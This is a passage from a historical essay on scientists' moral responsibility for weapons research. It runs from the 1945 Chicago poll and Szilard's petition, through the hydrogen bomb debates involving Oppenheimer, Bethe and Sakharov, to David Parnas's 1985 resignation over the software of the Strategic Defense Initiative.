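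The disclaimer undercuts the advice, because whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was mainly a question about Japan's leaders, on which the panel claimed no expertise. Its members did have the expertise to work out how to stage a demonstration, but they had only a few days. In *Martian perspectives*, Wellerstein says that nobody on the Manhattan Project put any technical effort into using the bomb to end the war without bloodshed. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, decided in old age that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and should have told the president.

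Von Hippel and Yoshida also point out that Franck's committee had wanted to show the bomb to the Allies to make arms control possible, whereas the panel asked whether showing it to Japan would end the war. They estimate that a night explosion over the middle of Tokyo Bay would have done no damage on land, but the flash would have faded to a tenth of its peak in about eight seconds, and few officials would have seen it. An explosion over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of the city would have left burned and flattened trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think this might have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the bombing of two distant cities did. They also doubt that Franck's version would have prevented an arms race with Stalin. The panel may therefore have been right, but it had done too little work to know.

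On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel. Committee member Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, dissented from using the bomb without warning. Gest recounts in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that Bard met with President Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made a full invasion of Japan unnecessary.

### What the poll asked

In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, a director at the laboratory, poll its scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes how he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some members of their groups. Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff, 150 people, took part. Daniels had left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division.

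| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective militarily in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
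| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the development as secret as possible and do not use the weapon in this war | 3 | 2% |

The voters may not have known the bomb would work. Daniels dated the ballot Thursday 18 July, two days after the first test, but the 18th was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the ballot before the test, which would fit Thursday the 12th.

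The larger difficulty is that the second option is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean exploding a bomb over empty Japanese territory, or dropping one on a naval base or a city and then pausing. The word "military" suggests a real attack, since the third option says "experimental" instead, but "before full use" suggests something less. If the option included bombing a city and then pausing, even Hiroshima would nearly qualify, since three days passed before the second bomb.

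People have therefore used the same 69 votes to support opposite conclusions. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the project's district, added them to the first option and wrote in his memoirs that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Gest prefers the sum that U.S. News & World Report printed in 1960, which adds them to the third option and gives 72% for a demonstration. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, reports over 80% for a demonstration, which requires adding the fourth option too. Of the 81 people who made a clear choice, 23 wanted whatever use was most effective and 58 opposed bombing Japan without at least a harmless demonstration first.

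None of the poll's options let scientists say that the work should stop, or that the laboratories should have closed when Germany surrendered. The question, as reprinted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, was how any new weapons "should be used in the Japanese war". Even the fifth option assumed that development would continue in secret.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard's petition of 17 July begins by describing a justification for the bomb that no longer applied. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 others at Chicago wrote that they had until recently feared an atomic attack, against which the only defense might be a counterattack with the same weapon. With Germany's defeat, "this danger is averted". They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused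 them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They did not ask him to stop the work. They expected the United States to keep its lead in atomic power, and argued that this lead obliged the country to show restraint.

Before the war, Szilard had wanted scientists to agree not to help with any lethal use of nuclear chain reactions, according to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, who had employed him at Oxford in the 1930s. Cherwell recalled this in a letter published with *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves, 1945). Szilard set the idea aside during the war with Hitler and did not revive it after Hitler's death.

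Szilard also softened the petition to gain support. The 3 July version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), gained 59 signatures. In it, he asked for a ruling against using the bomb in the present phase of the war and likened American air raids on Japan to German raids on England. He wrote that if Japan rejected published terms, the United States might need "a re-examination of her position" on atomic bombs. This was the only re-examination the draft mentioned, and it could lead to using them. The final version gained 70 signatures, but only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, signed it.

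Szilard doubted that the petition would change anything, but in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he told his colleagues that they should go on record anyway. He wrote that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting, even though protest was dangerous for those Germans and American scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. He argued that scientists who knew about the bomb had a greater responsibility to speak because the public knew nothing about it.

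At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, at least 67 people, including Gest, signed a separate petition calling for a demonstration of the bomb before its unrestricted use. Military authorities then stopped the petition's circulation there, saying it implied that a usable bomb existed.

At Los Alamos the petition depended on Teller, who decided not to circulate it. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), he admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He said he would quit if Szilard convinced him of the moral objections, but he was not convinced. He thought that no agreement could outlaw any one weapon, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to show people that the next war would be fatal. He also thought that scientists had built the bomb by accident and that this gave them no special claim to a voice in its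 use. His position again relied on the division of moral labour, though he wanted the public to have the facts so that it could decide.

Teller later gave a different account. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes him as saying that Oppenheimer had talked him out of "the right intention" by telling him that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure. Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice on using the bomb less than three weeks before Teller's letter. But Wellerstein notes that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter, with a note saying he thought they agreed on the main points. Oppenheimer may have influenced Teller, but the letter does not read as if Teller had given up his own opinion.

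Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send his petition through official channels. Gest traces it from Compton, who received it on 19 July, to Nichols, then to Groves, and finally to Stimson's office on 1 August. An officer there later recorded that nobody sent it on because the proper authorities had settled the question, the president was abroad, and the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel. But the panel had given the dissenters' case a few lines and rejected it. Truman did not see the petition before the bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Szilard tried to publish it soon afterwards, but Groves had it classified as secret again, and it stayed secret until 1958.

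Szilard was wrong to think that the only risk was displeasure. On the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to ask Cherwell what he and Szilard had discussed in 1943. If Szilard had been indiscreet, he could have been charged under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and Szilard was not charged.

The evidence about the other signers is weaker. Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition online, found two undated lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates they left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the lists do not show why anyone left. According to the museum's article, few signers continued in weapons work and many could not get security clearance, but it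 cites no records for this. It also says that others stayed away because they still objected to making nuclear weapons.

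## The hydrogen bomb: scientists who changed their minds in both directions

The Chicago poll of 1945 had no option for scientists who thought work on the atomic bomb should stop. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some physicists wanted to respond with a much larger weapon that did not yet exist, the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, asked its scientific advisers whether the country should build it. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light atoms such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

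Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949 and advised against building the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Within two years Oppenheimer and others had dropped their opposition.

### What the advisers recommended

In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for more production of bomb material and more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. But all eight members agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort on the Super, and they hoped nobody would ever develop it. They also wanted the government to declassify enough information to tell the public what such a weapon would do.

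The committee had serious technical doubts. An atomic bomb would have to ignite the deuterium, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. No experiment short of exploding a bomb could show whether a design worked. Even so, the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and its members opposed it anyway.

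They argued that the country had little military need for the Super. It would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and would devastate hundreds of square miles, far more than any military target required. Smaller versions would offer no saving over atomic bombs. If the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

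The members set out their moral objections in two annexes. James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer and four others also signed. They judged that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", warned that the Super might become a weapon of genocide, and concluded that it "should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the other annex, which called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

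Fermi and Rabi condemned the Super in more absolute moral terms than the majority did, but they proposed a more conditional policy. The majority wanted an unqualified American commitment not to build it. Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge, and they thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. Fermi later testified that one should "try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

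The majority also answered the race argument, writing that the Russians might well not produce a Super within a decade and that American work on one would not deter them from trying. The first point proved wrong. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) reports that the Soviet Union had recruited the young physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1948 to work on hydrogen bombs and tested such weapons in the mid-1950s.

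### The case for building it

Edward Teller had wanted a hydrogen bomb since the war. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the weapon was possible, nobody could prevent it, and scientists could only delay it by some years. He also thought international control would be more stable if governments knew the full extent of the danger.

Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, and his colleague Luis Alvarez began lobbying for the hydrogen bomb in early October 1949. Alvarez later testified that the physicists he spoke to had seemed enthusiastic. He named Rabi and Lee DuBridge among those he had reached before they talked to Oppenheimer, and both signed annexes opposing the bomb a few weeks later. His testimony encouraged the suspicion that Oppenheimer had talked them out of supporting it. But Oppenheimer's own opinion was changing too. That October he wrote to Conant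 that he was not sure "the miserable thing will work" but that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. This fell short of endorsing an all-out effort to build the bomb, yet the annex he then signed opposed ever producing it.

Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that the United States should not give up a weapon that an enemy could be expected to acquire. He doubted that moral arguments would restrain the Soviet government. If he was right, an American refusal would leave the Soviet Union as the only country with a hydrogen bomb.

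The commissioners could not agree, so they passed the question to Truman. In their letter, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they explained that they usually decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the Department of Defense. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. This process roughly followed the division of moral labour, but the public could not judge the scientists' advice because the government kept nearly all of the committee's report secret until 1974.

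According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, an essay about Oppenheimer's later security hearing, he offered to resign as chairman a few months after the decision because he had opposed the programme his committee would now advise on, but he stayed in the post.

### What the 1951 design changed

Truman had approved a weapon that nobody knew how to build. The 1949 plan was to use an atomic bomb to ignite one end of a cylinder of deuterium, with tritium to help start the burning, and let it spread along the cylinder. In *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), Los Alamos scientists reported that nobody yet knew whether the burning would spread or how much tritium it would need. As of August 1950, they found it "still impossible to say" whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible or made economic sense. Bethe recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that new calculations had by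 then shown that the optimism of 1949 rested on a very shaky basis.

Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, which was to use the energy of an atomic bomb to squeeze a separate supply of fusion fuel before it ignited. Compressed fuel burns much faster, so enough of it can burn before the explosion blows it apart. The United States successfully tested a device based on this idea in November 1952.

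Oppenheimer and his committee supported the new design in the summer of 1951. He explained why in 1954, at an Atomic Energy Commission hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". When the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, reminded him of the sentence about never producing a super bomb and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme, Oppenheimer said no, "It opposed the program."

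Oppenheimer testified that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He said that when people see something technically sweet, they generally go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success", as had happened with the atomic bomb. He could not imagine that the 1949 report would have had the same tone if he and his colleagues had known then what they knew by early 1951.

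Feasibility is a good reason to drop some objections but not others. It answers the objection that the Super might waste money and scarce tritium on a bomb that would never explode. It also strengthens the race argument, because Soviet physicists might find the same idea that two people at Los Alamos had found. An opponent who had counted on the weapon being very hard to build could honestly reconsider. But the majority had already considered what would follow if the Soviet Union succeeded and argued that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate, and a better design did not refute that argument.

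Learning that the Super would work did not weaken the moral objection either. The committee had condemned it because of what it would do to cities if it worked, and that danger was now more real.

Oppenheimer's testimony may not give his full reasons. He was defending himself against a charge that he had obstructed the programme, and a technical explanation was safer for him than a moral one. Other circumstances had also changed by 1951, since Truman had made his decision and American troops were fighting in Korea. Oppenheimer still told the hearing that the world would be somewhat safer if both sides could have avoided hydrogen bombs. He apparently kept his judgement of the weapon but no longer treated it as a reason to oppose the work.

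The habit he described is a serious obstacle to fulfilling the duty to re-examine. Scientists who postpone the argument until they have succeeded will have it only after the weapon exists and other people control it. Rotblat had heard colleagues at Los Alamos say the same thing.

Herbert York, one of the hydrogen bomb's designers, was the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which worked on hydrogen bombs. After the government declassified the 1949 advisory committee's report, he concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers' opposition had been basically correct.

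### Bethe refuses, joins and calls for a stop

Bethe, the wartime head of theory at Los Alamos, was a refugee from Nazi Germany. After France fell in 1940, he began studying how to penetrate armour on his own initiative, according to Physics Today's *Hans in War and Peace*. He admitted in 1954 that he and his colleagues had started thinking about the moral implications of the atomic bomb only when it fell on Japan.

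Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. He was tempted when Teller asked him to come back to Los Alamos in October 1949, but he discussed it with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, and they agreed that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the things they wanted to defend, even if their side won. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists publicly asked the United States to promise never to use the weapon first.

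Bethe changed his mind that summer, after the Korean War broke out. He later wrote that he joined the calculations hoping to prove that nobody could make a hydrogen bomb. Such a proof would have applied to the Soviet Union as well and would have made both countries safer. This was an unusually good reason for joining a dangerous project, because it was specific and the work itself would test it. The reason no longer applied after the spring of 1951, when the Teller–Ulam idea made the bomb look feasible.

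Bethe stayed, and spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to design the weapon. He thought the Soviet Union might find the same method, which was a substantial new reason to take part. In a 1968 newspaper interview he added that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that he had hoped to be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos. None of these reasons removed the objection he had given when he refused, since a war with hydrogen bombs would be as destructive in 1952 as in 1949. Bethe told the 1954 hearing that he had not resolved this difficulty.

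He did use his position to argue for restraint. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Cold War*, Heather McClenahan of the Los Alamos Historical Society calls him a conscience for the town and recalls his view that people who build the weapons need a say in how and where they are used. This view conflicts with the division of moral labour, but having a say in policy also gives a scientist a reason to keep doing the work.

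In *Letter from Nobel Laureate*, written in 1995 when he was 88, Bethe called on scientists in every country to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons and other potential weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones. He did not ask them to stop dismantling old weapons or looking after existing ones. He wrote that he was intensely relieved that nobody had used nuclear weapons since the Second World War, but horrified that countries had built a hundred times more of them than anyone at Los Alamos could have imagined. The world was now "rightly in an era of disarmament", he wrote, yet some countries were still developing new weapons.

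The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) lists York, Glenn Seaborg and Robert Wilson among its endorsers. The federation, which Manhattan Project veterans had founded, released the appeal on 25 July at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima. The federation had never made such an appeal in its 50 years, and neither had Pugwash. Several people at the conference remarked that scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments than of their colleagues.

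Bethe still believed that the atomic bombings had saved Japanese as well as American lives by ending the war quickly, and his appeal did not renounce his earlier work. At the same conference, Rotblat apologised to the Japanese people and called the making of the bombs unnecessary, and the federation's president objected. Bethe's appeal rested on the end of the Cold War, so he and Rotblat could agree in 1995 that scientists should stop working on nuclear weapons even though they disagreed about 1945.

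His view of refusal had also changed. In 1968 he had said that his own refusal would have made no difference, but in the letter he wrote that individual scientists could still influence events "by withholding their skills". Both statements can be true if enough people refuse together, which is the aim of an appeal to all scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Specter Haunts Us Still* reports that at 90 he suggested that the United States and Russia could each cut their arsenals to as few as 100 weapons, and perhaps eventually to none.

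### Sakharov counts the victims of testing

Sakharov contributed key ideas to the Soviet hydrogen bomb and became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1953, aged 32. He later recalled that he and his colleagues were convinced their work was vital to the balance of power and were fascinated by the scale of the task. Unlike the fear of a German bomb in 1944, the balance argument holds for as long as the other side has the weapon, so only disarmament can end it. In his memoirs, Sakharov sided with Teller on the 1950 decision. He thought Stalin would have seen an American refusal to build the Super as a trick or a weakness and would have gone ahead regardless. His view is evidence against the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, although he had not attended the Soviet leaders' deliberations.

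Sakharov first questioned the tests rather than the weapons. Teller had been promising "clean" hydrogen bombs that would produce almost no fallout. Sakharov (1958) replied with *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, which calculated how many people even a clean bomb would harm. Any nuclear explosion in the air releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Living things absorb it like ordinary carbon, and half of it takes more than 5,000 years to decay. Sakharov assumed that no dose of radiation is safe, and that tiny doses spread over billions of people would therefore cause a predictable number of illnesses.

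| Step | Sakharov's assumption | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary disease from carbon-14 | Each of 30 billion future people receives 0.00075 roentgen (a unit of radiation) per megaton, and 10,000 roentgens cause one case | 2,200 per megaton |
| Cancer and other harm from carbon-14 | These effects triple the total | 6,600 per megaton |
| Strontium and caesium in the fallout | These add half as much again | About 10,000 per megaton |
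| All tests so far | 50 megatons | 500,000 |

The victims include people who fall ill as well as those who die, and the harm from carbon-14 would be spread over about 8,000 years. Sakharov thought the estimate was conservative and that the true figure might already be a million.

Sakharov's calculation has held up well, partly by luck. The world had in fact tested about 95 megatons by the end of 1957, and reached 440 by the time atmospheric testing ended in 1980. Von Hippel applied Sakharov's method to the full 440 megatons and got 3 million people seriously affected by carbon-14. Modern estimates of dose and cancer risk give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Sakharov overestimated the future population and underestimated the risk of cancer, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Both calculations assume that harm stays proportional to dose even at very low doses. Nobody can confirm this by counting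 cases, because the extra cancers are too few to detect among the ordinary ones.

Sakharov thought nuclear testing was wrong partly because nobody could prove that fallout had caused a particular death, so nobody could be punished for it. Future generations also could not defend themselves. When defenders of testing compared its victims with those of car accidents, he answered that cars improve people's lives and that a careless driver is legally responsible. In a passage from his memoirs quoted in the online exhibition *Responsibility of the Scientist*, he described writing his paper on fallout as an important stage in forming his moral views on testing.

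He then took his objections to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and argued that the large tests planned for the following years were not all necessary. Khrushchev thought they were important for deterrence. He said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. In a preface to the 1990 reprint of Sakharov's paper, von Hippel writes that Khrushchev told Sakharov that scientists were responsible only for designing the weapons, and leaders for deciding what to do with them.

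Sakharov went on designing hydrogen bombs. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded one he had helped to develop, which had a yield of at least 50 megatons and was the largest ever. By his own figures, it would harm about half a million people. The following year, two Soviet laboratories prepared to test very similar weapons. Sakharov tried to have one of the tests cancelled as pointless but failed, and he remembered the helplessness he felt that day as a turning point. By then he accepted that individual tests could be unjustified, but he still believed in the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

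Staying inside did eventually give him some influence. When negotiations on a test ban stalled over how many inspections of suspected underground explosions to allow, he urged the government to accept a ban on tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963. France and China continued testing in the atmosphere, but they added only 31 megatons to the 409 that the other three countries had already exploded.

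The government took Sakharov off weapons work in 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. He never concluded that building the Soviet bomb had been simply wrong. In his memoirs he wrote that the balance of nuclear terror might have helped prevent a third world war, but that he was not at all sure of it, and that the question had not arisen in the early years.

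## David Parnas and the boycott of missile-defence research, 1985–86

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), paid for research into sensors and weapons, many of them to be placed in orbit, for destroying Soviet missiles in flight. Most people called it Star Wars. By 1985 the Pentagon office in charge hoped to spend $33 billion over six years.

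That summer David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from one of the office's advisory panels because he had concluded that the project could not do what the president had promised. Unlike the threat of a German bomb, the threat from Soviet missiles had not disappeared, but Parnas argued that SDI would not remove it.

### Parnas joins and resigns

Parnas, an American professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, did not object to weapons research in general. He had advised the US Navy since the early 1970s and had worked on the software that aims a fighter-bomber's weapons. Parnas (1987), in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite*, recalled that when the Defense Department recruited him for a panel in May 1985, he was told that SDI was a way out of the arms race and would end the fear of nuclear weapons. The panel was to advise on the computing needed to manage a battle against incoming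 missiles, and it paid its members $1,000 a day.

Parnas went to the first meeting and then spent two weeks writing papers on the problems the panel would have to solve. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays explaining why. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to have quit.

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) took the system's purpose from Reagan's words and worked out that its software would have to detect an attack, calculate the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check whether each shot had hit. He then asked whether anyone could trust such software enough to rely on it.

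### Why nobody could trust the software

Parnas explained that most engineering products behave smoothly. If the load on a beam rises slightly, the beam bends slightly more, so engineers can test it at a few loads and calculate how it will behave at others. But a tiny change in input can send a program down a path that nobody has tried, and a large program has too many paths to test them all. Programmers therefore work by trial and error. They release a program when new errors turn up rarely enough for managers to accept, and users find many of those that remain.

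Parnas thought a missile defence would rule out this method for three reasons. First, nobody could know the requirements in advance. To write software that recognises a warhead, programmers must assume what warheads and decoys look like to a sensor, and the Soviet Union could change both on the day of the attack. The programmers also could not know which satellites and communication links would survive the first minutes. A program might meet its specification and still fail because the specification was wrong.

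Parnas's second argument was that the missile-defence software could not be tested realistically. Even a minor change to the software in a military aircraft required long tests on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to battle, and these still missed some errors. Only a full nuclear attack would test a missile defence in the same way.

The third was that there would be no time for repairs. Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and notes about debugging on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam, but an attack with nuclear missiles might be over in half an hour.

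Parnas also doubted that better programming methods would make the system possible. He had spent years applying the best academic methods to a Navy program, in a project that the Navy had expected to take two to four years and that was still running in 1985. He had found that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and that they worked best for people who had already built something similar, which nobody had done for SDI. Mathematicians could prove that some programs were correct, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines and showed only that a program matched its specification. Software that wrote other software would also need a reliable specification. The artificial intelligence of the time relied on rules of thumb, with programmers adding more whenever a case went wrong, and Parnas trusted the resulting programs even less than ordinary ones. He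 did not expect to be able to build the system even after 20 more years of research.

Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, argued that the United States could not give up deterrence, the threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons, for a defence it did not trust. It would keep its own missiles, so SDI would not achieve its purpose of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The argument applies even though the defence might work the first time, because nobody could know that beforehand, and a government would have to know it before disarming.

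Parnas sometimes went further than arguing that the system could not be trusted. He told the Los Angeles Times that he did not believe anybody was going to build it, and he spoke of "very fundamental mathematical problems". The computer scientist John McCarthy objected in *Computing for SDI*, a draft from July 1985, that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is a fair answer to the claim that the task is mathematically impossible, but it does not answer the argument about trust, because knowing that verification is possible in principle does not help a president decide whether to rely on a particular system.

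### Colleagues who wanted the money anyway

Parnas wrote in his resignation letter that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the president and the public that they had "no technological magic" (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, The New York Times). He expected the SDI office to find experts who disagreed with him. He wrote that many people saw the programme as a "pot of gold" for research and as a puzzle that was fun to work on.

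Some colleagues agreed with Parnas about the software but still wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. Parnas devoted his last essay to this view. He asked whether taking the money was honest when the public was paying for the hope of a defence, but he said he was no expert on moral questions and argued mainly about efficiency. In his experience, the officials who chose the Pentagon's research projects often did not understand what they were buying, and the SDI office was too busy promoting its programme to judge the work. Nobody on his own panel had built battle-management software, and all its members stood to profit if the programme went on. He concluded that a body of scientists and engineers could fund any good research on its merits.

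Parnas was blunter two years later in a magazine interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987). He said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI was not real had repeatedly told him "it is good for my laboratory". He also said old friends had written to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. He gave no names or numbers, so it is unclear how common this view was.

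Parnas also said that the officers in the SDI office saw their job as getting more funds for it, and believed that a higher authority decided what was best for peace. This is the division of moral labour again, but it does not excuse the scientists who kept quiet about their doubts, because officials depend on scientists to tell them what is possible. Even on this view, scientists fail at their part of the job if they privately think a project cannot work but let officials go on believing that it can.

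Parnas, who had a university post, expected to lose all his military contracts at once for speaking out. He did not, although he soon decided that he wanted no more contracts from the US military. Richard Ruquist, a physicist who had worked on missile defence since 1966, gave up his job at a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme publicly. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job* that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.

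### The panel's reply

James Offutt, the naval officer at the SDI office to whom Parnas had addressed his letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not produce reliable software. But he said SDI was a research programme, and that he had asked Parnas and the others to look for new techniques. He was convinced computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Other critics thought Parnas had given up too soon on a system that nobody had yet designed. That July, Charles Seitz, a computer scientist who stayed on the panel, said he was not convinced either way. He later argued for feasibility in a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Bowyer (2002) uses to teach computing ethics.

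The remaining members met for 17 days that summer and published their findings in December as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They concluded that the software could be built with technology that might exist "within the next several years". But they agreed with Parnas that a full-scale test was impossible without a war, that software of this size would contain errors, and that neither mathematical proof nor artificial intelligence would be enough. They also judged that the contractors' designs they had seen were not feasible, because the contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an afterthought.

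The Eastport Study Group proposed a design that would make the software simple enough to test. The contractors had assumed close coordination, with every weapon having access to information about every target. The panel instead proposed small battle groups of satellites that would mostly act independently, under a loose chain of command. Groups that chose their own targets would sometimes fire at the same missile twice, so the United States would have to buy extra weapons, but the panel's preliminary simulations suggested that the groups would need only about 20% more shots to destroy as many missiles.

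Testing would work as it did for American nuclear missiles, which had also never been tested at full scale. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 trials out of 20, planners can estimate how a large number of them would perform, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. In the same way, engineers could test one battle group and draw conclusions about all of them. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argued for using many small computers, because if one failed, the others would keep working.

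This is a good answer to the fear that a single error could disable the whole defence, but a weaker one to Parnas's point about unknown requirements. The inference from one group to all of them holds only if the groups fail independently, but they would all face the same attack. A new decoy that fooled one group would probably fool many others. The panel wanted different companies to build the groups so that they would not share the same errors, but all the companies might share a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys. Simulation is limited in the same way, since it can include only decoys its programmers have thought of. The panel admitted that simulation could not completely replace testing, and that some coordination, such as preventing too many warheads from reaching one area, would be hard to test directly.

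### A smaller purpose

The Eastport Study Group also had a more modest goal than Reagan's. Its members did not expect systems deployed in the 1990s to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful because Soviet planners could no longer be sure how many warheads would get through. By the decade after 2000, with a better system, the United States might no longer have to rely solely on the threat of retaliation.

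Parnas's argument does not refute the claim that a defence Americans could not trust might still worry a Soviet planner, who could not be sure that it would fail. But this is a different justification for SDI, because the defence would strengthen deterrence instead of replacing it, and the United States would keep its nuclear weapons. The benefit would also have to outweigh the countermeasures and additional nuclear weapons that Parnas expected the development of SDI to provoke. Slayton's *Discursive Choices*, a paper on the scientists' boycott, records that the programme stalled arms-control negotiations, although it never produced a working weapons system.

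Officials did not describe the purpose of SDI consistently. In January 1985, a White House pamphlet described it as research that might strengthen deterrence and would inform a decision on deployment in the early 1990s. Yet when Parnas joined in May, he heard that SDI would end the fear of nuclear weapons. Nearly five years after Reagan's speech, *Future SDI (Strategic Defense Initiative) decision making* found that people still disagreed about the programme's goals, and that some thought the main goal had changed from defending the population to improving deterrence.

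The defence of SDI as basic research is stronger where research could settle the question. In 1987 an American Physical Society study panel found too little progress on laser and particle-beam weapons to judge whether they would ever work in a missile-defence system, according to The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. More experiments could reduce that uncertainty. Parnas thought the software was different, because nobody had experience of a real attack and no laboratory could supply it. An obstacle that research cannot remove is a strong reason to stop. If more research could show whether something will work, it may be reasonable to continue for a limited time, provided the research itself does little harm.

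It is easy to miss when a justification lapses in this way. Everyone at Los Alamos knew when Germany had surrendered, but no event made it clear to people working on SDI that its purpose could not be achieved. Someone with the technical knowledge had to work that out, and many who had that knowledge were paid by the programme or hoped to be.

### The university pledge

Parnas resigned alone, but around the same time many university scientists were jointly refusing SDI money. Professors at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge at the end of the 1984–85 academic year. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported in October that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses. A majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, as had a third of Harvard's physicists.

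The science and engineering faculty who signed the pledge called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS). They argued that anyone who took part would lend their university's name to a programme of doubtful scientific value when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to help win support in Congress. This reasoning partly avoids the replaceability argument, because another laboratory that did the research could not lend it Cornell's reputation.

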